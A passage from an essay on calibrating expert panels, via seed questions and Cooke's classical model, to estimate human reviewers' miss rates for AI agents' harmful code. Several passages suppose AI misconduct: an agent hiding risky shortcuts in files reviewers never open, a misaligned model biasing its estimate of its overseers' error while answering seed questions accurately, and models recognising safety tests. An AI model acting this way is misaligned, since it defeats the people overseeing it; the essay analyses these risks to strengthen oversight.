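Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications, but not performance. All nine experts on the Great Lakes panel had strong credentials, yet their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. It makes sense to recruit people with different kinds of knowledge and use the seed questions to find out who can turn that knowledge into good percentiles.

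Human factors researchers, who study how people make mistakes at work, should do well on the questions about the effect of rarity, the overlap between two reviewers' errors and the pharmacy's checks. The seeds could also show whether they overestimate how much of what they know from other industries applies to code. In the simulated factory, specialists of this kind predicted actual error rates poorly.

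Working reviewers know how people behave late in the day with 30 changes still waiting, so they should have an advantage in estimating rates of rushed approvals and of flaws that people notice but let through. They may also underestimate how much they miss, because nobody tells them about it afterward. If so, the true answers in the trials will repeatedly fall above their 95th percentiles. The reviewers should come from other companies, because the developer's own staff would be estimating their own failure rate. A member of the developer's staff could join the discussion to explain how the work is done, without giving estimates.

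AI evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They have probably seen more of the flaws that agents produce than anyone else on the panel, and the questions about the agent's flaws and its notes would show whether that experience helps. But an evaluator could easily do well on those questions and badly on questions about what a tired engineer will notice.

Skilled forecasters are used to giving probabilities and finding out whether they were right. They may know little about code review, but their ranges could reflect their uncertainty more accurately than a specialist's would. General skill has its limits, though. Cooke and Goossens report that, over six years, Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated when predicting up to 12 hours ahead than further ahead, perhaps because their scientific models were better at short range. If the forecasters on the panel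 gave accurate but very wide ranges, they would receive little weight beside an equally accurate specialist with narrower ones.

An analyst should not read too much into how each group does on its own topics. Two or three seeds on a topic are too few to show that someone is good at it, and the classical model gives each expert only one score for statistical accuracy. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the seeds across the subjects or, if there is enough money, convening a separate panel for each. For code review, a single panel of eight, with two people from each group, seems better because the target question combines all four kinds of knowledge and the experts can share what they know before they answer separately.

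## What expert elicitation about AI has shown

Researchers have already convened expert panels on other AI risks, mainly to estimate how much a language model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The experts had to judge what test results imply for untested conditions, as a code review panel would have to. In a few cases the true answers have since become known.

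### Panels on cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully with the help of a language model. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without a model's help. The experts then looked at five puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and estimated the chance of success if each puzzle was the hardest that the model could solve. The experts followed the IDEA procedure in two separate groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle, and answered no seed questions.

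The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The higher range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. One group decided that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The other decided that real attacks are much messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

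A developer who had convened only the more sceptical group would have seen little sign of this dispute, because that group's members agreed closely. Experts on code review could split in the same way over whether planted flaws resemble real ones, so two separate discussions may be worthwhile. The questions also need careful testing. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread what was being asked.

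Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the same procedure to a whole ransomware attack, including the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The work took weeks because each expert made up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group prepares its experts with advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, also question the experts' reasons. But the researchers weighted all the experts equally, rather than by their accuracy on questions with known answers.

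Instead, the researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. As the researchers acknowledge, the whole group could be far from the truth, so this check cannot replace seed questions.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This difference may be partly an illusion, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Two experts who put a miss rate at 0.1% and 2% differ by only 1.9 percentage points, but by a factor of 20 in how many harmful changes they expect to get through. Some answers also showed signs of carelessness. One expert's estimate with AI help was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave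 the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Biological risk, and a trial that tested the experts

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

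Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. By the specialists' own reasoning, their headline figure of 0.3% was therefore out of date almost immediately. A panel's estimate for a future AI agent could go out of date just as fast, so the question should specify the agent.

Nobody can observe a risk of 0.3% a year directly, but a later trial gave the experts something they could be right or wrong about. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of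 each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

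This is the closest of these studies to a panel on overseers, because forecasters estimated how often people would fail at a difficult task with AI help. The median forecaster expected 73% of the novices with language models to fail, and about 95% did. That is about four successes among 77 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% for the success rate. The forecast implied a success rate of 27%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

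The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. All 77 forecasters were also predicting the same trial, so their shared mistake counts as only one observation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could raise people with little training to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done on a computer. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the laboratory trial that models would help novices less than expected on those tasks.

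Parry and colleagues also did something close to performance weighting. They scored everyone's percentiles on 12 questions with known answers and selected the 15 people who scored best, a group of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18% among these 15 and 0.3% among all 77. Selecting the best scorers changed the median little compared with the disagreement among the 77, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

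### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

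Both groups seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and experts had given 24.6%. These figures overstate the error somewhat because they leave out the advances that did not happen. For example, if someone gives ten events a 10% chance each and one occurs, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average probability for events that occurred is only 10%.

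More recent surveys show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had about nine months earlier. A single upward revision may only reflect new information, but forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting to it too slowly, since they could have predicted the later revisions.

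This survey series also shows how easily a question can produce the wrong number. One question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. An answer of 20% for rapid progress predicts that 20% of the panel will choose it, and an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer. Readers pointed out the problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

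Estimates of human error have one advantage over forecasts of AI progress. Human attention does not change greatly in a year, as AI models can, so old experiments on how people miss rare targets are still informative. But the estimates are harder to check, because a developer may never learn its reviewers' true miss rate, whereas the outcome of a forecast is usually known by a set date.

The two kinds of mistake in this record could add up on an oversight panel, because both would make the estimated miss rate too low. Experts who underestimate AI will imagine an agent with cruder flaws than the real one, and experts who overestimate people will imagine sharper reviewers. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one tournament, one laboratory trial and a few surveys, but the possibility is a good reason to include seed questions on which an optimistic expert would do badly.

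### Panels made of language models

Experts who understand both AI and a particular risk are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for these experts, and using language models to simulate experts as a replacement or supplement. Language models are reasonably good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in a spring 2026 forecasting competition.

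Comparisons with human forecasters can depend on whether scores are means or medians, though. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a Brier score of 0.0225 for expert forecasters with 0.1352 for o3, where lower is better. The experts' score is a median, and their mean was 0.1573. If o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, o3 had a slightly better mean than the experts.

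Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a model panel on a safety case. The case argues that an AI system cannot give meaningful help with cyberattacks, and they wanted probabilities for its defeaters as inputs to a calculation of confidence in the whole argument. Their version of the Delphi method has four steps:

1. A program creates 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigns each one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.
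2. Each copy reads a description of an event and gives a probability for it. A high randomness setting makes the answers vary.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the program stops. Otherwise it gives the copies a summary of the answers and asks again, for up to five rounds.
4. The program averages the answers, giving more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

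To validate the procedure, they tried it on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The model panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, who had more recent information, but its probabilities were less extreme and therefore less informative.

The panel then gave seven of eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the possibility that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. They consider this consistency an advantage over human experts, but a biased panel could be equally consistent. The weights have the same weakness, since a copy that sticks to a wrong answer gets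 more weight than one that corrects itself. General forecasting questions are also a poor test of whether a model can judge a safety argument.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used questions closer to their subject. They showed panels of five simulated experts various AI agents' success rates on sets of hacking tasks and asked them to predict the rate for an agent left out of the data. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' rates.

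An error of five percentage points is small for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it could turn a true miss rate of 1% into an estimate of 6%, which is useless to a developer with a 1% limit. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges of plausible values contained the truth 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals.

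Agreement with human panels was mixed. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried of the two human groups by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The model therefore looks like a typical expert, but this comparison can't establish which group was right. On the ransomware attack, Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that their simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but much lower quantities. The humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

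### Weighting models by their seed scores

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) weighted language models by their answers to seed questions. They used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, a fifth of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets. Each model gave a probability for every answer option.

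They call their method "Cooke-style", but it does not use Cooke's scores for statistical accuracy and information. A model's score in a subject is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers:

s = (1/N) Σ ln p(correct answer)

Each model's weight is proportional to eˢ. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% on all ten seeds, so that its eˢ is 0.80. Another gives it 90% on nine seeds but only 0.1% on the tenth, so its eˢ is 0.46. In a panel of two, they would get 64% and 36% of the weight. One confident mistake therefore greatly reduces a model's weight, though the weights are still much more even than in the classical model, where one expert often gets nearly all the weight.

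Weighting made little difference with three strong models. On MMLU, the weighted panel answered 94.0% of questions correctly, and a simple majority vote answered 94.2% correctly. Weighting helped more with seven models of varying quality, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 83.8% with equal weights to 87.8%, although the best single model scored 88.0%.

The researchers then added unreliable members to the panel, using simple programs rather than real models. Some answered at random, some were confidently wrong and some always chose the same option. Majority voting got worse quickly as more of them were added, while the weighted panel held up best. But giving each member a single weight for all subjects worked almost as well, because these members were unreliable in every subject.

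Separate weights for each subject were more useful when a member was unreliable in only one subject. In one test, the researchers combined three real models with five programs that were usually right but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy in economics was 67.4% with equal weights, 84.7% with one weight per member and 88.9% with separate weights for each subject. Zheng and Zhang conclude only that their method gives the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it is not the best on every measure. They warn that the weights may not carry over if the seeds do not resemble the targets. They drew their seeds at random from the same exams as the targets, so the experiment could not test this.

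### Whether a model panel could estimate overseer error

A model can answer hundreds of seeds, while a human panel tires after 15 or 20. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time, the counting test used earlier for human panels would detect the problem 12% of the time with ten seeds and 87% of the time with 100. However, the developer still needs 100 true answers, and new trials of reviewers cost the same whether people or models predict the results.

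A model panel is also cheap to repeat with different wording or new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their simulated experts gave strangely low estimates for the size of a ransom. Their written reasons showed that most had multiplied the amount by the share of victims who pay, because the question was ambiguous. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates moved much closer to those of the human experts.

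A large panel of AI models may provide very little independent judgment, because its members share training data. Lorenz and Fritz found that, after discussion, different simulated experts based on the same model differed by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, while the same simulated expert run on different models differed by 4.4 points. If the errors of n experts have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 50 copies and a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2 experts. Using models from several companies would help, but those models are also trained on many of the same books and websites.

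Models may also have seen the answers to the seed questions. MMLU has been public since 2020, so high scores on it may partly reflect memorization. Seed questions about trials that have not yet taken place avoid this problem for both models and people.

The hardest objection to using models as experts is that they may have a conflict of interest. A developer might ask a model how reliably people catch mistakes made by that model or a closely related one. A misaligned model would have a reason to give a low miss rate, because that would make the developer more willing to rely on human review. Seed questions offer limited protection, since a model that recognised them could answer them accurately and bias only its answer to the target question. In Barrett and colleagues' study, the defeater with by far the lowest probability, 19%, was that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. That estimate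 may well be reasonable, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o-mini was being deceptive, but an outside reviewer would have good reason to discount a model's opinion on that particular question.

For now, a developer could safely use a panel of models to rehearse the elicitation, while still taking the estimates in the safety case from people. The developer could find ambiguous wording before the human experts meet, and the models' reasons might suggest kinds of flaw that none of the experts had considered.

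## Whether skill on seed questions carries over to novel ones

Suppose a panel's 90% ranges contain the true answers to 14 of 15 seed questions about trials of code reviewers. The developer now wants the same panel to estimate how often reviewers will miss harmful changes from next year's agent. The panel's good record supports that estimate only if four premises hold:

1. The seed scores measure a stable skill and not just luck.
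2. Experts who show this skill on the seeds also have it on the target question.
3. The target question resembles the seeds in the ways that matter.
4. The miss rate stays roughly the same for as long as the safety case relies on it.

If one of these is false, the panel could still be right, but its record would no longer be a reason to think so.

### Luck and skill

Good evidence suggests that experts differ by more than luck. When researchers scrambled the answers within 49 panels, the experts' scores changed in ways that chance could not explain. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke also cites an analysis by Lin and Bier that found experts' statistical accuracy varied more than it would by chance.

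Measuring those differences with a few questions is harder. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how well seed questions distinguish three imaginary experts whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. With ten seeds, the 60% expert outscores the 90% expert 14% of the time. About 20 seeds are enough to tell those two apart, but even 50 would not reliably distinguish the 80% expert from the 90% expert. That smaller difference still matters to a safety case, because the truth exceeds the 80% expert's 95th percentile one time in ten, twice as often as it should.

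The weights can also depend heavily on a single question. In one panel that Cooke examined, with eight experts and 23 seed questions, the leading expert had 77% of the weight. Removing one seed question could lower this to 41% or raise it to 100%.

A developer who uses seed scores only to remove the worst experts is therefore relying on the better-supported part of the premise.

### Skill with probabilities or knowledge of the subject

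In 2015, Bolger and Rowe, two critics of performance weighting, argued with Cooke in *Risk Analysis* about what seed questions test. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises the exchange. Bolger and Rowe think that seed scores mainly reflect skill at describing probabilities. Someone who knows little about a subject but is well calibrated can outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to expect the high scorer to do better on the target question.

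The classical model can give nearly all the weight to the expert whose medians are less accurate. Suppose a forecaster and a security engineer answer ten seed questions about error counts. The forecaster's medians are often wrong by a factor of five, but each 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, and eight of the ten contain the true value. The engineer's medians are always within a factor of two, but the ranges are so narrow that six of the ten miss. If the misses fall evenly above and below, the forecaster's statistical accuracy is 0.83 and the engineer's is 0.0018. The engineer's information score is about five times higher, but the forecaster still gets about 99% of the weight.

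According to Rae and Alexander, Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration rather than closeness to the truth, and he sees no reason why calibration on the seed questions would not carry over to the target questions. In the abstract of his published response, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he also complains that the critics' evaluation did not use the extensive public data on expert performance.

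Cooke has chosen the quality that matters more for a safety case. The engineer's 95th percentile was too low on three of the ten seed questions, and a developer who trusted it could approve an unsafe system. The forecaster's wide range might fail to show that the miss rate is below the limit, but it would be less likely to mislead anyone. But the panel loses most of what the engineer knows. Analysts who use the classical model do not adjust an expert's answers, as Colson and Cooke point out, so they cannot keep the engineer's medians and widen the ranges.

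It is less obvious that calibration carries over. General knowledge questions do not make good seeds, and the Dutch weather forecasters were less well calibrated at long range than at short range. Neither would be true if calibration were a general skill. It seems to depend partly on knowing the limits of one's knowledge, which an expert can judge well in one area and badly in another. How far calibration carries over then depends on how closely the target questions resemble the seeds.

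### What would settle the dispute

The direct test is to wait for the answers to the target questions and see whether the experts with high seed scores did better on them. Researchers have rarely been able to do this. According to Colson and Cooke, the answers later became known in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones. The results from the panel on office rents are encouraging, but its seed questions were similar to its target questions.

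Researchers can also test whether skill carries over by comparing the Great Lakes panel's predictions for 2025 with official figures as they appear, though they can never check its estimates for a world without the invasive species.

Hanea and colleagues share the critics' concern about the lack of tests on real targets. Participants in their own forecasting tournament answered the same broad kind of question every year, so the results are mostly evidence about whether skill is stable over time, and offer little evidence about whether it carries over to a different subject.

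Researchers could run a better experiment on overseers by asking a panel 15 seed questions about this year's agent and then 20 questions that stand in for targets, such as the results of trials with a newer agent or a heavier workload. If the top scorers' 90% ranges still contained about 90% of the answers, calibration would have carried over, as Cooke expects. If their medians were no closer to the truth than the other panelists', Bolger and Rowe would be right that the scores do not identify knowledge. Both results could easily occur together. The experiment would need several panels, since 20 questions can reveal only severe overconfidence.

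Cooke also argues that choosing experts by their scores should do little harm even if the skill doesn't carry over. It would be odd if people who beat the average on the seed questions were consistently worse than average elsewhere. At worst, he says, they would be like experts chosen at random.

But a randomly chosen expert is much worse than a panel. Rae and Alexander explain that when experts' estimates fall on both sides of the truth, averaging cancels some of the error. Averaging greatly improved the Australian defence panel's ranges. If the classical model gives one expert all the weight for a skill that doesn't carry over, the developer loses the benefit of averaging.

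### When experts deserve special standing

Rae and Alexander ask why an expert's estimate of a risk should get more weight than a layperson's. They consider three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting.

They doubt that private information helps much with major accidents, because there are too few past cases to learn from. Experts also seldom find out whether their estimates were right, so experience doesn't make them better. They cite a study in which insurance underwriters judged the kind of death rates they dealt with at work and did only slightly better than other people. Some people are better forecasters in general, but only a track record can identify them, and rare events provide too short a record.

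Understanding of causes is more promising. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse can calculate its strength from well-tested physical laws. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms". They seem to mean cases where a few known causes, preferably from one field, determine the result. They say that predicting how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect global temperature is very different from predicting how the international community will respond to climate change.

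Rae and Alexander's argument is about major accidents, and it applies less strongly to an ordinary miss rate. Reviewers make mistakes often enough for a trial to measure the rate, and experts who see the results can learn from them. The argument applies fully to a miss rate of 0.01%, which no practical trial could confirm. Rae and Alexander note that standards for safety-critical systems often demand failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. An expert who accepts such a figure is in practice endorsing the design. Similarly, an expert who says that reviewers miss 0.01% of harmful changes may be expressing approval of the review process.

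Human behaviour is also hard for experts to predict. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist at all where an outcome depends heavily on what people do. That seems too pessimistic for short, repetitive tasks, which psychologists have studied for decades, but it is fair for predictions of how a whole company will behave under pressure.

### Three target questions

Suppose the reviewers will have to read 100 changes a day instead of 50, which halves the time for each change to less than five minutes. Any extra misses would come mainly from people checking less when they have less time. The agent and the software stay the same, and the developer can run short trials at the higher workload to supply seed questions. This case comes fairly close to a well-understood local mechanism, although reviewers might also start to rely on the automated tests, or managers might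 relax the rules.

Experts may still be very unsure how large the effect is. The Dutch construction panel's 90% range for the effect of stress would turn a 1% miss rate into anything from 1% to 50%. But a panel that had predicted the results of several workload trials would deserve some trust on this question.

When a more capable model writes the code, an expert's knowledge of reviewers still applies, but their knowledge of the agent may not. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 1% of familiar flaws and 21% of unfamiliar ones. An expert who knew both figures exactly could still underestimate the overall miss rate by a factor of six by underestimating how common unfamiliar flaws would be.

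Some of the new flaws may also be much subtler than a revealing file name. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small clues, so a model could recognize an agent-written safety test as a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

The developer can at least test this kind of extrapolation. Before each new version's trial, the panel could predict how many of that version's flaws reviewers will miss. After several versions, each expert would have a record of predicting the change from one agent to the next, which is what the target question requires. Such a record would take years to build and would support an estimate only for a change of similar size between versions.

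Suppose an agent submits an argument that a new model is safe, and the argument uses concepts that no reviewer understands. The developer doesn't need a panel to estimate how often unaided reviewers would miss a bad argument. If they can't tell good arguments from bad ones and approve 95% of everything, they will miss 95% of the bad ones.

If an AI assistant explains the argument, the miss rate depends largely on whether its explanations are correct and honest, a mechanism nobody yet understands well. There are also no seed questions of the same kind, because nobody can establish the true answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same difficulty in training. A developer can train an agent on a task whose results people can check and hope that it does equally well on a related task whose results they cannot check, but the developer cannot directly measure whether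 it does.

The paper suggests studying tasks that specialists can check easily but other people cannot. A reasonable seed question for an oversight panel could be based on ordinary engineers reviewing cryptographic code with an AI assistant's help, with cryptographers supplying the correct verdicts. But the gap between an ordinary engineer and a cryptographer may be nothing like the gap between the best human reviewer and a far more capable model. A good record on seed questions therefore gives almost no support to the panel's estimate of the error rate in overseeing such a model.

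### How long an estimate lasts

The code review panel's target question covers a single month with a fixed agent and the same engineers, so it is reasonable to assume that the miss rate stays constant. People's attention changes slowly, and the developer can plant a few flaws each month to check for a large change.

The assumption becomes much weaker once the developer retrains the agent. Training on reviewers' decisions removes familiar flaws and leaves unfamiliar ones, so the miss rate can rise quickly. If each round removed half of the remaining familiar flaws in the earlier example, the rate would rise from 2% to more than 4% after two rounds and more than 10% after four.

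A better model can raise reviewers' miss rate even if each flaw in its work is as easy to spot as before. Its work has fewer flaws, and people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. The model may also produce work faster, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

The miss rate could also jump from one version of an agent to the next. An agent might learn through training that reviewers never open files marked as automatically generated. If it then put most of its risky shortcuts in those files, the miss rate could go from 1% to over 50%, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

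A good record on past questions doesn't protect against an unforeseen jump in the overseer's error rate. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance that next year's agent will find a gap in oversight that causes such a jump, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. If they agree about this year's agents, they will give the same answers to seed questions about those agents and receive the same score, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them is right about next year's.

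Even if the target came from the same pool as the seeds, 15 seeds without a surprise would be weak evidence that the target won't bring one. By the same calculation that applies to planted flaws, the upper limit on the chance of a surprise on any one question would still be 18%. Even a smaller chance can matter. If the miss rate is 1% in ordinary conditions, a 10% chance of a change that raises it to 50% makes the expected miss rate 5.9%.

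Adding more experts will not help if they all overlook the same possibility. Rae and Alexander point out that when every estimate falls on the same side of the truth, the error of the panel's average is no smaller than the expected error of an expert picked at random.

### Other questions to ask the panel

The developer can respond by asking for something that the panel's record supports better. Each way of doing this has a price.

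One option is to split the target question into parts, some of which have known analogues. The average miss rate depends on how often reviewers miss each kind of flaw and on how common each kind is. Trials can supply good seed questions about how often reviewers miss each kind, but experts would still largely be guessing how common each kind will be in a new agent's code. Splitting the question shows which estimates are mostly guesses and lets different specialists answer different parts.

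Rae and Alexander, however, say the evidence is mixed on whether splitting a problem into parts makes forecasts more accurate. The analyst may divide the problem wrongly, or an expert may misunderstand which part a question covers. Splitting also assumes that the analyst understands the structure of the problem better than the experts do, but the developer may have hired the experts for that understanding.

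Errors in the parts of an estimate can also compound. Suppose the answer is the product of three quantities, and the experts' 90% ranges reach a factor of three above and below each median. The 90% range for the product reaches a factor of about seven each way if the errors are independent, and 27 if they all go in the same direction.

Conditional questions avoid some of the guessing. The panel could estimate the miss rate twice, once assuming that a tenth of the agent's flaws are unfamiliar and once assuming that half are. With the figures in the example, the estimates would be 3% and 11%. The developer could then use the estimate that matched its agent. But someone would still have to find out what share of the flaws are unfamiliar, and reviewers tend to overlook those flaws. Each condition also adds a question for experts who tire quickly, and the list cannot include a condition that nobody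 has thought of.

An upper bound may be enough for a safety case, but honest bounds will often be too high to be useful. For example, an expert might defend a bound of 21% by arguing that the new agent's flaws will be no harder to spot than the unfamiliar kinds seen so far. At ten harmful changes a month, this would allow up to 2.1 through, which is 21 times the developer's limit. Bounds are also hard to test. If an expert's 99% bounds actually hold only 95% of the time, there is still a 46% chance that they will hold on all of 15 seed questions.

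The developer could instead widen the panel's range to match the errors experts have made in the past. Based on individual experts' past probability estimates, the upper end of a 90% range would be 36 times the estimate. For the upper end to stay below a 1% limit, the estimate would have to be under 0.028%, or about one miss in 3,600 harmful changes. A smaller factor may be appropriate for a panel than for an individual. But any factor taken from past studies corrects only for the kinds of mistake experts made in those studies. Many safety cases would also fail for lack of a better estimate.

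### Declining to give a single probability

The panel could also report how much of its uncertainty is ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides this. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Those three faces suggest that the probability of rolling a star is one in three, but anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have a star.

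Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for a claim Belief, which here is 1/6. Plausibility, here 4/6, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. An expert can express all three by dividing a total of 1 among evidence for the claim, evidence against it, and ignorance.

Two experts might assess the claim that reviewers will miss more than 1% of a new agent's harmful changes. The first assigns 0.1 to evidence for the claim, 0.3 to evidence against it and 0.6 to ignorance. The second assigns 0.25 to evidence for it, 0.75 to evidence against it and 0 to ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for the claim by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 25% for both experts. But the claim's Plausibility is 0.7 for the first expert and only 0.25 for the second. The first answer should worry a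 developer much more, because that expert considers most of the relevant facts unknown.

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. These two questions take little effort to ask, and from the answers a reviewer of the safety case could tell whether the experts disagree about the evidence or about how much evidence is missing.

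Combining the answers is harder. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4.2%, and another gives 3% with a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that experts may state Belief less accurately than probability because they have had less practice with it.

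Cooke opposes this whole approach. In the 2021 interview, five years before Lohn's brief, he dismissed "countless" alternative representations of uncertainty as having no foundation, and asked what a "degree of possibility" implies about anything else. This objection is serious for a panel on overseers because seed questions can test percentiles. If an expert's 95th percentiles are well calibrated, the truth should exceed them about once in 20 questions. It is much harder to say what result would show that a Belief of 0.1 was wrong. If the developer replaced percentiles with Belief and Plausibility, it would lose the testing that made the panel more credible than a group of colleagues. Reporting both would avoid that loss.

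Rae and Alexander go further and suggest using experts mainly to describe a risk and the evidence about it, instead of measuring it. Experts could explain which kinds of flaw reviewers are likely to overlook, and why, without claiming to know how often. Rae and Alexander admit that this approach is inconsistent with regulations based on numerical targets. A developer whose argument needs a miss rate of 1% or less would have the same problem, and would have to redesign the argument or the system so that safety no longer depended on that rate.

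## Using an elicited error rate in a safety case

Suppose the panel's combined 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for code review of this year's agent are 16, 214 and 894 misses in 10,000 harmful changes, or about 0.16%, 2.1% and 8.9%. The developer has to decide whether one reviewer per change will keep approvals of harmful changes to 0.1 a month.

### From percentiles to expected harm

Three percentiles do not give an expected number of harmful approvals, so the analyst fits a smooth curve to them. A common choice for an unknown rate is the Beta distribution, whose height at a miss rate p is proportional to:

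p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

A beta distribution with parameters a and b has a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 32) matches all three of the panel's percentiles and has a mean of 1/33, or 3.0%.

The parameters also indicate how much information the panel's opinion carries. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Someone who started with that curve and watched reviewers catch 31 planted flaws in a row would arrive at Beta(1, 32). The panel has therefore supplied about as much information as a perfect score on a 31-flaw test, which is useful, but a larger test could easily outweigh it.

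The expected number of harmful approvals is calculated from the mean error rate. With ten harmful changes a month and a mean of 3.0%, it is 0.30 a month, three times the limit. Using the median would give 0.21, which is too low because the distribution extends much further above the median than below it. Using the 95th percentile would give 0.89, which describes a bad case rather than the average one. All three figures exceed the limit here, but one can exceed a limit while another does not, as the Korean railway panel's results showed.

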